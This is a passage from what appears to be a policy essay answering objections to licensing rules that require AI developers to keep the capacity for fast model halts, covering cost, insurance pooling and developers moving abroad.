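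Another objection is cost. Spare GPUs, night staff and drills are expensive, and the expense would burden a small company more than Amazon or Google. A licence could apply only to companies above a certain size, and a fast block costs little compared with a fast rollback. Lost revenue is a harder problem because it gives a developer a reason to delay a halt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could pool this risk, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. Such a club would need rules to stop careless members from relying on careful ones to cover their losses.

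Finally, developers could move their servers to a country without such rules, or users could turn to foreign models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading, but that the United States can regulate it at home without stifling competition. The EU ties a company's duties to where it sells a model, so moving the servers does not remove them. To escape those duties, a developer would have to give up the market, and few would willingly give up Europe or the United States. This approach gives regulators little power over people who run downloaded weights and sell nothing, wherever they are.
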